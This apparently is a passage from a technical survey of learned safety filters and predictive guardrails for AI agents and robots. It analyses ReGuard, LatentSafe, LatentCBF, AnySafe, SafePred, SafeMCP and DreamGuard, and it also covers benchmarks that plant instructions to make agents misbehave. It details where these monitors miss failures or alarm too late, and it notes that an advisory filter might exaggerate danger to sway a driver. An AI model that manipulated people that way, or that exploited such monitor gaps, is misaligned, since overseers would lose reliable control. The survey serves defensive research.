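Here s⁺ and z⁺ are the world state and latent state after the action, l is the margin, and V is the safety value. The equation is essentially the earlier recursion for the safety value function, applied to one action at a time. The filter's monitor accepts or rejects an action based on the sign of Q, and its fallback is the action with the highest Q.

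Because the formula uses an expected value, even a perfectly trained ReGuard would take some risks when outcomes are random. If an action leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, its expected value is 7. The filter accepts the action as long as the margin right after it is positive, even though the action ends in failure one time in ten. A filter designed for the worst case would reject it.

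### Why the recursion needs a discount

Q-learning, the type of reinforcement learning used here, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them by applying the recursion over and over. For the safety value function as defined so far, this can go wrong even in trivial cases. Take the agent with $100 after it has declined the contract. If it spends nothing more, its margin stays at 80 and its next state is the same as its present one, so the recursion becomes

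V = min{80, V}.

The correct answer is 80, but every lower number also solves the equation. If the network's first guess is −10, no amount of training on this equation will correct it. The recursion is not a contraction, meaning that applying it repeatedly need not shrink an error.

According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the remedy comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*. It mixes a little of the present margin into every update:

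V = (1 − γ)·l + γ·min{ l, V(next) },

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and V(next) belongs to the best next action. For the agent that has declined, the only solution is now 80. With γ = 0.9 and a first guess of 0, successive updates give 8, 15.2, 21.7 and so on, and each one removes a tenth of the remaining error. ReGuard applies the same formula to Q, with the margin taken after the action.

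This remedy changes the value that training converges to. In the contract, the balance stays at $10 after the last payment, so the value there is −10 for any γ. With γ = 0.9, the value one step earlier is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7, and the value of signing is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (−7) = −1.3.

| State | Margin | Value without discount | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, first payment made | 50 | −10 | −1.3 | 6.8 |
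| Second payment made | 20 | −10 | −7 | −4 |
| Third payment made | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With γ = 0.9, the filter still narrowly rejects the contract. With γ = 0.8, signing scores +6.8 and the filter accepts the contract, although it always leads to failure. The decision changes at a γ of about 0.884.

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Setting γ = 0.8 therefore amounts to assuming a 20% chance that the episode ends after the first payment, with $50 to spare, and only a 64% chance that the third payment falls due. Any error from discounting overstates safety, because discounting mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the undiscounted value.

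A γ close to 1 keeps this error small for short episodes. At ReGuard's setting of 0.99, signing has a value of −9.1. But agents may work for hundreds of steps, and even at 0.99 the filter can miss a harm that comes late enough. Suppose the contract's whole payment were due at the end, so that the margin stayed at 50 for some time and then dropped to −10. If it stayed at 50 for 19 steps or more, signing would have a positive value and the filter would allow it.

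Moving γ closer to 1 reduces this problem but slows the correction of errors, so there is a trade-off between accuracy and stable training. Chen, Li and colleagues' multi-step method controls the two with separate parameters and looks several steps ahead in each update. ReGuard's one-step updates carry information about a failure back only one step at a time, so the filter has to learn that the second payment is fatal before it can learn that the signature is. In tests on simulated and real humanoid robots, the multi-step method found the boundary of the safe set more accurately than the one-step method.

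Another way of discounting preserves the sign of the score. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by a discount and then take the minimum. They work this out for reaching a target and note that avoiding a failure set is analogous. For the contract, the discounted margins with γ = 0.9 are 50, 18 and −8.1, so signing scores −8.1. With γ = 0.8 it scores −6.4. The filter rejects the contract in both cases, because multiplying by a positive number cannot turn a failure into a success. El-Hajj and colleagues also prove that their recursion is still a contraction. However, the score of a distant failure is very close to zero, so a small error in a neural network could flip its sign. Nobody seems to have tried this version on a language-model agent.

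### Turning a language model into a value function

ReGuard's network is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Pandya and colleagues treat the logits as Q-values instead, so the number for "A" in a multiple-choice answer is an estimate of how close the agent will come to failure if it answers "A".

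In each training cycle, the model chooses an action, mostly at random at first and rarely at random later. The simulator returns the new text and the new margin. The software stores the result, draws a few stored results, calculates the right-hand side of the discounted recursion for each, and adjusts the network to move Q toward that value. Training on the driving task took 400,000 iterations. An agent that learns this way has to fail many times, so it cannot learn on real roads or with real money.

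Deep Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. In a safety filter, such an overestimate can make a hopeless situation look recoverable. Double deep Q-learning reduces this bias by using one copy of the network to choose the next action and a second copy, whose updates lag behind, to score it. ReGuard saves memory by storing the two copies as small sets of adjustments to the same base model.

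Language causes two further complications. The vocabulary is large, at 128,256 tokens, and a model trained only for safety could drift into gibberish. Language-model training usually limits such drift with a penalty for departing from the original model, but this would shift the Q-values and could change their sign, which the monitor depends on. Pandya and colleagues instead let the filter choose only from the base model's most probable tokens, taking as many at each step as are needed to cover 90% of the probability. This keeps the text readable but limits the fallback to tokens that are likely under the base model. If the base model gives "steer right" a probability of 95%, the filter can only choose "steer right", even when that is fatal.

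The other complication is that a reply consists of many tokens, but the world changes only once, after the reply is complete. ReGuard therefore discounts only at the end of a reply and uses γ = 1 between tokens within it. With a discount of 0.99 at every token, a 50-token piece of advice would reduce the weight of future outcomes to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, before the car had moved.

### Switching and blending

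In use, the filter scores the nominal action. If Q is positive, the action goes through unchanged; otherwise, the filter replaces it with the fallback's action. ReGuard takes only the situation and the nominal action as input, so one trained filter can work with many agents, including ones whose weights are secret.

When the output is a letter, the fallback simply takes the answer with the highest Q. For whole sentences the result would still be poor English, so ReGuard blends the two sets of numbers and samples each token with a probability proportional to

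exp{ (base logit + β·Q) / T },

where T is the usual temperature, which controls how random the text is, and β sets the weight of safety. Pandya and colleagues used β = 38 and T = 1. The base model's logits are typically 20 to 30, while the Q-values lie around 0.5 to 1, so a large β is necessary to make safety count. At this setting, an advantage of 0.1 in Q makes a token about 45 times as likely relative to another with the same base logit. The filter still samples, however, so it can sometimes produce a token that scores badly for safety.

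### The driving test

In the first simulation, a car moves at a constant 10 m/s on a track with two round obstacles and cannot brake. Every half second the agent reads a description of the car's position, heading and distances to the obstacles and edges, and answers "steer right", "steer straight" or "steer left". Pandya and colleagues chose this task because the true state has only three variables, few enough for conventional methods to get close to the ideal filter. They stress that they are not proposing to let language models drive cars.

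A car that only had to avoid failure could circle in an open part of the track forever. ReGuard's training for this task therefore includes a goal as well, the right-hand end of the track. With t as a target margin, positive once the car has arrived, the formula becomes

Q = (1 − γ)·min{t, l} + γ·min{ l, max{t, best next Q} }.

A positive value now means that the car can reach the goal without failing on the way. A low γ makes the filter too strict when the task includes reaching a goal, whereas in problems like the shopping and contract examples it makes the filter miss distant harm. Suppose the obstacle margin stays at 1 and the target margin is −2, −1 and then 0.5 over three steps, after which the run ends. With γ = 0.99, the first action scores 0.46 and passes. With γ = 0.8, it scores −0.24, and the filter would reject an action that leads safely to the goal.

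The results below come from runs in which each policy steered throughout. The last two columns compare each monitor's judgement of an action with what happened when the policy's own recovery took over after that action.

| Who steers | Reached the goal | Failed | Recoverable actions accepted | Doomed actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference controller with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
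| Policy trained on the reference's labels | 81.9% | 16.2% | – | – |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 99% | 56% |
| Policy trained on a language model's labels | 44.4% | 55.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 2% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 95% | 5% |

The reference controller failed in 13.2% of runs, perhaps because failure was already unavoidable from some starting positions. If so, about two thirds of ReGuard's failures may have been unavoidable too. It is impressive that ReGuard came this close to the reference from text alone, with a one-billion-parameter model.

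The 56% is the most worrying number in the table, because it means the monitor approved 44% of the actions that put the car in a position from which ReGuard's own recovery policy failed. Yet the monitor agreed almost perfectly with the reference controller overall about which positions were safe (an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement). Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor's value function is close to the reference's but overestimates what the recovery policy can do. In other words, the monitor has learned fairly well which positions the reference controller could recover from, but ReGuard's recovery policy is somewhat less capable.

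The general-purpose models are now weak baselines, since all of them date from 2025 or earlier and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. As monitors, GPT-5 rejected nearly everything and Llama-3.1-70B accepted nearly everything, so neither could tell the cases apart. GPT-4o was wrong almost every time, which is far worse than random answers would have done, so it may have misread the question or the software may have misread its answers.

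### Why a good driver cannot rescue a late alarm

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to guard three other Llama models, with one, three and eight billion parameters. The same filter gave the highest success rate with all three. The alternatives used the one-step classifier described earlier, which hardly benefited from any recovery policy. This was true even of the policy trained on the reference's labels, even though that policy had driven better on its own than ReGuard.

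The simulated car covers 5 m per step and has a turning radius of 12 m. If it is heading straight for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 m, it has to start turning as sharply as it can at least 8.4 m before the obstacle's edge to get past.

| Distance to the edge | Can a full turn still avoid it? | One-step monitor on "steer straight" | Monitor that looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
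| 12 m | Yes | Accepts, since the car will be 7 m away | Rejects |
| 7 m | No | Accepts, since the car will be 2 m away | Rejects, but too late |
| 2 m | No | Rejects | Rejects, but too late |

The one-step monitor calls the fallback at 2 m, when no driver could prevent a crash. Its predictions were correct every time, since neither of the first two steps caused a crash, so training it to make the same prediction more accurately would not help. The monitor would need to predict whether the fallback could still save the car *after* this step.

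ReGuard's joint training already accounts for whether the recovery policy can still prevent failure, because Q includes the best continuation. A builder therefore cannot freely swap the recovery policy afterwards, since a monitor trained with one policy will call a weaker one too late and a stronger one earlier than necessary. The 44% of doomed actions that ReGuard let through are a mild case of the same mismatch.

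Most guardrails for language models check a single step. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) criticizes them because they may detect a bad outcome only after the model has committed to it. *JANUS* (2026) addresses this problem for agents in general by training a monitor to write a short forecast of where the run is heading and then judge the proposed action. Its reinforcement learning rewards both the forecast and the verdict, but the forecast is text, whereas ReGuard uses a number with a defined meaning.

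### The shopping test

In the second simulation, the agent sees a shopping cart as the text of a web page. The cart costs more than the user's budget of $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. (Here the budget has to count only at checkout, because a cart that starts above the limit would otherwise be a failure from the first step.)

One of the carts shows how the safe set works in this task. It holds seven items priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. Llama-3.1-8B removed the $68.50 item and then the $23.95 item, after which it could still have succeeded. It then removed the cheapest item, at $14.47, which made failure certain, because even using its last two removals on the two most expensive items would have left a total of $50.99. It removed two more items and checked out at $118.98. ReGuard and GPT-4o both ended at $40.94.

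| Model | Carts within budget |
|---|---|
| ReGuard | 7 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ReGuard's base model | 5 of 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 of 8 |

Training therefore improved ReGuard's result by only two carts over its base model, which is too small a difference to show much about whether training helped. The training took 150 hours on one graphics card, and ReGuard only matched GPT-4o, which had not been trained for the task. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model may already have a near-optimal recovery policy for common web tasks like this one. If that is right, prompting a capable model is worth trying before training a filter. Prompting would be cheaper, and the models now available are much better than GPT-4o.

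In this test, ReGuard managed the cart by itself instead of correcting another agent, so the test evaluated the fallback policy but not the complete filter. The score also doesn't measure whether the user would have wanted the two items that were left.

### Advising a driver

In the third simulation, ReGuard can only give advice. Llama-3.1-8B plays a human driver who reads one sentence of advice and chooses how to steer. The cooperative version of the driver has no special instructions, while the reluctant version follows advice only if it sounds very urgent and otherwise deliberately does something else.

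In this experiment, the prompt contained the reference controller's answer, so ReGuard did not have to work out the right action. For the reluctant driver, the prompt also included an explanation that only urgent advice would work. The experiment tests whether the filter can phrase a known answer so that the driver follows it, and whether it gives the advice at the right time.

| Driver | Advice | Reached the goal | Failed |
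|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | None | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Cooperative | ReGuard, only when the monitor objects | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Cooperative | Untrained base model at every step | 82.4% | 16.6% |
| Cooperative | ReGuard at every step | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Reluctant | None | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Reluctant | ReGuard, only when the monitor objects | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| Reluctant | Untrained base model at every step | 42.9% | 56.7% |
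| Reluctant | ReGuard at every step | 53.3% | 46.5% |

Pandya and colleagues report that ReGuard, used as a filter, cut the cooperative driver's failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. The reluctant driver's rate fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. Both comparisons are with a driver who gets no advice.

The untrained base model is a better baseline, because it also had the correct answer in its prompt. When the trained and untrained models both gave advice at every step, training lowered the cooperative driver's failures by only 1.5 percentage points, from 16.6% to 15.1%, so most of the benefit evidently came from the answer in the prompt. Training lowered the reluctant driver's failures by 10.2 points, so it seems to have made the model more persuasive. The experiment did not include an untrained adviser that gave advice only when the monitor flagged a problem, which would have separated the effect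 of timing from the effect of wording.

The filter also did worse than constant advice from the untrained model. One plausible reason is that the monitor waits until only good driving can save the car, when the driver may not follow the advice. A filter that gives advice would need a larger safety margin than one that controls the steering. The filter already intervened at 62.1% of steps with the cooperative driver and 72.4% with the reluctant one, and a real driver who heard urgent warnings that often would probably start to ignore them. The training signal depends only on where the car ends up, so it does not discourage the filter from exaggerating a danger to influence the driver.

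### Does ReGuard reliably avoid catastrophe?

Pandya and colleagues claim in the abstract of the July 2026 version that their guardrails reliably prevent catastrophes such as collisions and bankruptcy without making agents worse at the task. The results are good for a first attempt, but "reliably" is too strong. ReGuard crashed or left the road in nearly one drive in five and went over budget with one cart in eight. When it acted as an adviser, a quarter of the cooperative driver's runs failed even with the correct answer available. Bankruptcy was not tested, since the largest possible loss in the shopping test was an overpriced cart.

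The tests were also easier than real use would be. The two obstacles on the track never moved, so the filter trained and drove on a single course. It may have learned much more about that course than about obstacles in general. Testing it with the obstacles moved would have been an easy way to find out. The shopping result is based on eight carts, too few to distinguish a reliable filter from a moderately good one.

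The experiments support the design. Training on outcomes produced a far better driver than training on a language model's opinion of each action, and learning the monitor and the fallback together avoided the late alarms of the one-step classifier. Both findings are comparisons, so they give a builder no basis for claiming an absolute failure rate, such as one in ten thousand.

Pandya and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper, where they offer no formal guarantee that the learned filter will keep an agent safe and point to statistical methods that could provide one after training.

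Apart from the need for a reliable simulator, the main limitation they name is that each filter works for only one fixed definition of failure. Training took 66 hours for the driving task, 80 for the advice task and 150 for shopping. A company that changed its definition of harm, or whose customers defined it differently, would have to train again for each definition, unless someone finds a way to specify the definition when the filter is used.

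## Predicting harm with a learned world model

ReGuard learned to drive by crashing a simulated car many times, but most agent tasks have no accurate simulator. Developers who have only records of past actions and their results can train a world model on those records and run the safety check on the model's predictions. Robotics researchers have developed this method furthest.

### A robot that learns not to spill

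Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of sweets without spilling any. It is hard to write a margin function for a spill, and just as hard to simulate a soft bag and its contents. A person can easily tell from a photograph, though, whether there are sweets on the table. Their filter, LatentSafe, therefore has four learned parts:

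- an encoder, which turns camera images into a latent state z
- a transition model, which predicts the next latent state from z and an action
- a failure classifier, which replaces the margin function and gives each latent state a number, positive if it looks safe and negative if it looks like a failure
- a safety value function V(z), with a fallback policy.

The value function comes from the same discounted recursion as ReGuard's, except that the transition model supplies the next state. Training starts from a recorded image and uses the model to predict the result of each action, so it causes no further real spills. But the recordings must already include some spills. The robot arm dataset had 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled sweets.

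At run time, the filter predicts the next latent state for the proposed action. If that state's value is above a small positive threshold, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the fallback.

In a simulated task, the robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not turn negative until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter raised the rate of safe completion from 64% to 80% and cut the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. Another filter used the same world model but estimated the probability of failure instead. It completed 68% of runs safely at one threshold and only 8% at a stricter one.

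LatentSafe could be compared with the exact solution on a simulated car. Its fallback, which used images and the car's heading, kept the car safe when it started in 240 of 250 states that the exact controller could handle. A filter that knew the car's true position kept it safe in 246. With the real bag, a policy trained on bad grasps often spilled about 85% of the sweets. When the filter was added, all but one of the runs that still spilled lost less than 5%. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly optimised value function would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

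### Why the learned value function is a poor barrier function

LatentSafe switches between the nominal action and the fallback, so the robot may keep the sweets in the bag but never lift the bag. A barrier filter would change the nominal action only slightly. The exact safety value function is a barrier function, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that a learned one usually isn't ready to use as one, for two reasons.

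First, a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels saturates, giving nearly the same high number to every safe image and nearly the same low number to every failure. The value function V learned from these outputs has the same problem. Suppose V is 0.9 everywhere in the safe set and −0.9 everywhere else. The condition V(next) ≥ r·V(now) then holds for every action that stays inside the set and fails for every action that leaves it, whatever the value of r. The filter can't slow the robot's approach to the boundary, because V contains no information about the distance to it.

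Their theorem limits how steep the value function can be:

L_V ≤ L_l · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

Here L_V and L_l are the largest slopes of the value function and the margin, and L_f limits how much one step can magnify the gap between two nearby states. When γL_f < 1, the bound implies that a smooth margin is enough to make the value function smooth. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues conclude that a smooth margin is necessary, which does not follow from an upper bound. They trained with γ = 0.995, so L_f would have to be below about 1.005, and they acknowledge that nothing ensures this in a latent space.

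The theorem still suggests a fix, which is to add a penalty to the classifier's training that keeps its slope close to a small target value on the lines between safe and failed examples. The penalty needs no new labels. In a car simulation, it reduced the largest jump in the margin between successive steps from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, with no loss of accuracy.

The second reason is that the training data comes from the fallback policy, so the value estimates are reliable only for cautious actions. But a barrier filter has to score actions close to the nominal one, such as dragging the bag along the table. The fix is to let the nominal policy act in half of the imagined runs. In those runs, the update also uses the nominal policy's next action instead of the safest one, so the learned function is no longer exactly the safety value function. It is probably more cautious, because the nominal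 policy cannot be safer than the safest continuation.

The repaired filter, LatentCBF, accepts an action a if

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ r·(Q(z, a_safe) − ε),

where a_safe is the fallback's action and ε a small allowance for error. With ε = 0.05 and r = 0.85, if the fallback's action scores 0.45, any other action must score at least 0.39. There is no quadratic program to solve here, because the learned functions are not linear in the action. The software scores about 7,600 candidate actions, discards those that fail the condition and executes the one closest to the nominal action, all in about 10 milliseconds. If none passes, the fallback acts.

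Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues report that in the car simulation, with smoothing, the barrier filter's corrections were 45% smaller on average than those of a switching filter with the same value function (1.1 against 2.0). Without smoothing, they were only 13% smaller (1.3 against 1.5). The gap widened partly because smoothing increased the switching filter's corrections from 1.5 to 2.0. It reduced the barrier filter's corrections only from 1.3 to 1.1.

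The robot results are more persuasive. The nominal policy had learned both safe and unsafe grasps, and each filter had 60 runs:

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, without smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only LatentCBF turned most of the dangerous runs into successful ones. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe motion, a version trained without the nominal policy's runs moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials. LatentCBF has the form of a barrier filter, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues state that its learned components rule out formal guarantees.

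### Changing the definition of failure

These filters share ReGuard's limitation that each one works for a single definition of failure. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user set the definition at run time by supplying a picture of the outcome to avoid. The margin becomes

l(z; z_c) = −cos(p(z), p(z_c)),

where z_c is the latent state of the user's picture, cos is the cosine similarity, and p is a small network trained to keep only the features that matter for failure. A state counts as a failure if l is at or below a threshold δ. During training, any recorded image can play the part of the forbidden outcome, so the value function and the fallback learn to take z_c as an input.

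In a car simulation with 50 different constraint images, the filter wrongly accepted 8% of the unsafe states when it used the network p, and 48% when it compared the world model's latent states directly. With p, its fallback kept the car safe for 92% of the starting states, about as many as a filter trained for one fixed obstacle (91%).

Agrawal and colleagues choose δ by conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out examples. They collect pairs of images that a user would regard as the same failure and compute l for each pair. With 999 pairs and a permitted miss rate of 10%, δ is the 900th smallest value. For a new pair from the same source, l is then at or below δ at least 90% of the time. This guarantee covers the similarity of two images, but the filter applies δ to the value function, and the calibration does not account for the value function's errors.

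On a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table, AnySafe recognised a forbidden region that two fixed filters missed. Each filter had been trained for a different region, and the missed region lay halfway between those two. The user's picture still has to resemble something in the training data, and p needs detailed labels of where the objects are. A picture may also be a poor way to specify harm for agents that work with files or money, since deleting the only backup looks like any other deletion.

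### Asking a language model what will happen

Large language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what commands and buttons do, so they can serve as world models for computer work without further training. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to guard agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. It focuses on actions that look harmless at first. For example, an agent setting up a project may change the operating system's own version of Python, which gets the project running but breaks other programs that need the old version.

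Before each action, the guarding model receives the task, the agent's current plan, up to seven recent steps, a text version of the screen, the proposed action and a list of safety rules. It writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen and a long-term forecast of whether the action helps the task, blocks it or cannot be undone. It then lists the rules the action would break.

A fixed formula turns the broken rules into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action goes through. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation and advice, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts. The published algorithm does not specify what happens when the attempts run out.

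Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm and WASP, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the guarding model. OS-Harm contains computer tasks with planted instructions or opportunities for the agent to misbehave, and WASP tests web agents against planted instructions. HarmonyGuard, run with the same guarding model, also checks actions against written rules and gives feedback, but it makes no forecast.

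| Guardrail | OS-Harm: rules followed | OS-Harm: task completed | WASP: rules followed | WASP: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but these results are weak evidence that long-term prediction helps. Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. On the 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent followed the rules in 41 without a guardrail and in all 44 with either SafePred or the general safety prompt. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35.0%, which is also the figure for the whole benchmark. The other numbers imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks (25%) with SafePred, compared with 10 without a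 guardrail.

The ablations removed one component at a time and used the same 44 tasks. Without the long-term forecast, the agent completed 10 tasks and broke a rule in about three. It completed 8 without the short-term forecast, 9 without the revised plan and 7 without the advice on each step. These differences from the corrected baseline of 11 are small.

SafePred increased the average OS-Harm task from 133,000 to 248,000 tokens and from 79 to 233 seconds. HarmonyGuard was just as slow. Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller guarding model on about 1,600 forecasts by larger models. With it, the agent followed the rules in 94% of the OS-Harm tasks and completed 23%, but the training forecasts also came from OS-Harm.

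*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the predictor on the server that gives the agent its tools. Before each call runs, the predictor describes in text the state that would follow. If that state is unsafe, the server blocks the call. Otherwise, it removes the tools that could cause irreversible harm from that state. For example, an agent with an administrator account might lose the tool that disables the firewall but keep the one that opens a single port. The model first learns to predict results and future hazards from recorded runs, then imitates 2,000 worked examples, and finally trains by reinforcement learning with rewards for the correct safety label and the correct list of tools. *SeerGuard*, which is for agents that operate phones, similarly combines predictions of the next screen with a risk assessment.

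*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested designs modelled on SafePred with four newer agent models. When the forecast could block an action, the safety score on digital workflows rose for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. Task completion stayed the same for one agent and fell by 1.2 to 8.4 points for the others. On household tasks in a simulated home, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three. The agents used 6.3 times as many tokens on the workflows and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. When the forecast was optional advice, the effects were small and mixed, and GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast in the household tasks.

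### Keeping a compact record of risk

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by predicting vectors instead of text. A small language model, used without further training, turns the instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into vectors. A recurrent network updates a fixed-size latent state at each step, so the filter does not have to reprocess the transcript. The filter predicts the next latent state from the current one and the proposed action, and two further networks score that prediction. One estimates whether the action will do immediate harm, and the other estimates how much risk has built up over the run.

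The world model first learns to predict the vector of the next observation, then trains on runs in which the first harmful step is labelled. The target for the build-up score is 1 at the labelled step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at all earlier steps.

At run time, DreamGuard combines the immediate score p₁ with two running averages of the build-up score, p₂ and p₃. Leaving out the weights, the formula is

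S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

Scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 give S = 0.61, so several low scores can together trigger an alarm. The filter blocks the action if p₁ reaches one threshold, holds it if S reaches another, and otherwise lets it pass. Conformal prediction sets both thresholds from safe runs, so it limits false alarms, whereas AnySafe's calibration limits missed failures.

Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which harm builds up over several steps, and used the same thresholds on three benchmarks of more immediate attacks. They ran SafePred on the same recorded runs:

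| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds per call on average, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds. The DreamGuard and SafePred papers measure different things, so SafePred's detection rates in the first are not directly comparable to its much better results in the second. An agent can follow the rules without any help from its guardrail, and in a recorded run the agent cannot act on SafePred's advice.

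Judging by the percentages, the SafetyDrift test set appears to contain only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. DreamGuard's alarms there came 3.6 steps before the harm on average, although its training targets were zero when harm was more than three steps away. The filter may therefore detect the kind of task that ends badly as well as approaching harm. On ASSE-Security, it raised the alarm before the harmful step in only 35% of unsafe runs.

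The ablations on ASSE-Security are better evidence that prediction helps. When the filter scored the current latent state instead of the predicted one, it caught about as many unsafe runs (76.1%), but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. Without the recurrent state, it caught every unsafe run but flagged 74% of the safe ones. Skipping the first training stage raised the false alarm rate to 92%.

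Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard live, with GPT-5.1 as the agent, on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. The outcome was safe in 35 of the unsafe cases, compared with 9 without a guardrail and 32 with the best alternative. The agent completed 47 of the harmless tasks, compared with 49 without a guardrail. For this test, they set the permitted false-alarm rate to 60% of safe runs, so the calibration guaranteed very little. DreamGuard does not propose a replacement for an action it stops, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation.

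### Text or latent vectors

| System | What it predicts | What follows a rejection | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | Next latent state and its safety value | The fallback acts | None |
| LatentCBF | Safety value of each action | The closest accepted action | None |
| AnySafe | How close the robot will come to a pictured outcome | The fallback acts | Miss rate of the similarity measure |
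| SafePred | Effects of the action, in text | The agent tries again with advice | None |
| SafeMCP | Next state in text, and dangerous tools | An error message to the agent | A theorem that assumes exact probabilities |
| DreamGuard | Next latent state and two risk scores | The action does not run | False-alarm rate on similar safe runs |

A person can read forecasts written in text, and the builder can cover another kind of harm by writing a new rule. Latent predictions are hundreds of times faster, but DreamGuard would need new labelled runs to detect a new kind of harm.

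In SafeMCP, Wang and colleagues call a state unsafe if it is a failure or if every available action is certain to lead to an unsafe state. Their theorem is the claim that every other state has an action with no risk of reaching an unsafe one. This is true when outcomes are certain but not when they are random. If a state's only available action leads to failure half the time, the state does not count as unsafe, yet it has no risk-free action. The theorem also concerns the true probabilities, not the language model's forecasts.

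The robotic filters have no proof either, but they approximate an ideal filter that the theory defines. If the world model, failure classifier and undiscounted value function were exact, the states with V ≥ 0 would form a forward invariant set. The car experiments could therefore measure how far the learned filter was from the ideal one.

Predicting risk with a language model does not guarantee invariance. SafePred's decision rule does not check that an approved action leaves a safe one available at the next step. A capable model may well add up the contract's three payments and advise against signing, but the method does not guarantee this.

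## Computing permitted actions from logs and written procedures

SafePred and DreamGuard forecast harm with neural networks, and neither comes with a bound on how much harm it will miss. Baheri and Wei use a much simpler world model, a table of how often each tool call led to each result. The errors in such a table follow known statistics, so Baheri and Wei can compute a certificate, a proved bound on the probability of failure. The MENTOR system starts from an organisation's written rules and needs no counts.

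### From logs to probabilities

The engineer first chooses the true-or-false facts and the tool types, as in the example of the file-handling agent that had to protect customer records. For each combination of state and tool type, the engineer then lists every state that could follow. The list doesn't need probabilities, but the guarantee fails if a possible state is missing, so the engineer should include any state that might be possible.

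The probabilities come from the logs, but estimating them from every logged result can be wrong because logs are not a random sample. An agent decides what to do next based on what has happened so far. For instance, an agent that gives up on a tool after the first error leaves few records of the tool in the runs where it worked badly. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a sample budget n for each combination before anyone looks at the logs. They use only the first n results, and they treat a combination with fewer than n results as unknown. A company that has already studied its logs can't validly set n afterwards, so for such logs they recommend a different statistical method or a separate set of data.

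The share of the n results that led to each state is the estimate. Around it they draw a confidence set, which contains every list of probabilities whose total distance from the estimate (the sum of the absolute differences) is at most

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2)·R / δ ) ).

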